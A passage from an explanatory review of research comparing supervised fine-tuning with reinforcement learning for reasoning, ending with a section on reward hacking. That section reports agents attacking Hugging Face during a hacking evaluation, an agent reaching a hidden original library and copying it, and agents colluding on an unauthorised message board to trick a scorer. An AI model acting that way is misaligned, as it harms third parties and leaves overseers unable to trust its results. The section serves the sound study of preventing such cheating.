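Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse and traced it to the training prompts. They used the card task and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the model could ignore that part of it. When the test prompt asked for numbers instead, the model kept answering with the old words. Scoring those answers under the old rule brought success back to nearly its normal level, which showed that the model could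 still solve the puzzle but no longer followed the instructions for naming moves.

This resembles CoinRun, where the coin never moved during training, and the remedy was similar. Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each example and stated them in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then worked well with names the model had never seen. For harder puzzles, it also needed examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these tasks.

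Hou and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on different amounts of data. They trained a model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning sampled eight answers per question, while ordinary SFT used only one correct answer per question, about 15,000 in total. With 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With all 138,000 answers, including the wrong ones, it matched reinforcement learning. SFT on a mixture in which 10% of the answers came from a larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

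In both studies, many of the best examples came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained, so these replies do not show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. Answer format may also explain part of the gap. One of Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test in which most questions have ten options. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably could not parse many of the model's answers.

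*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on new subjects first fell and then recovered with longer training, so a short experiment can make supervised fine-tuning (SFT) look worse than it is. Training on verified solutions with long reasoning helped, whereas training on poor solutions made results worse. However, the models became less safe as their reasoning improved. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared examples written by two models and found that the ones that were easier to imitate led to worse results on new problems.

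There is also an argument that the SFT objective itself is partly at fault. Its gradient is

∇ log π = (1/π) ∇π,

so an example token that the model gives a probability of 1% has a weight of 100, while one with a probability of 50% has a weight of 2. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies the gradient by π to remove this factor. On a set of competition problems, ordinary SFT lowered one model's score from 6.68 to 2.48, whereas the corrected version raised it to 8.56. Varied examples and a better objective could both help, so this result does not contradict Lin and colleagues' explanation.

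Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the fine-tuned model may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the version with the best score.

### When cheating earns the reward

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The company looked for causes in the models' training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original and copied it, and the reward for matching it reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

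Some tasks in the evaluation also appeared impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents with impossible tasks worked together to trick the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

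Impossible tasks are dangerous during training because only cheating can earn a reward. If three attempts in a group of four fail honestly and one cheats successfully, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the cheat has an advantage of 1.73 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.58.

A designer can remove such tasks once they are known, but OpenAI notes that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable as intended. It is also hard to distinguish cheating from a clever shortcut that the designer may want. OpenAI plans to use reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour across its reinforcement learning and to set thresholds for intervening during training. Those reward models will also need protection from overoptimisation, since OpenAI lists persuading a reward model as a known form of reward hacking.

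Learning to hack a reward can also affect a model's behaviour in other settings. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack their reward became more misaligned in separate evaluations, while those that never learned to hack did not. Telling the model in its training prompts that the hacking was acceptable kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked, although a model trained this way still learns to hack.

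Designers can also reward the agent for reporting that it cannot solve a task. If every such report earns 0.3 and a solved task earns 1, the agent gets more reward on average by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 30%, even on solvable tasks. The designer can instead include some tasks known to be impossible and reward the report only on those. A successful cheat must still earn less than an honest report, so the checker has to examine how the agent reached its result.
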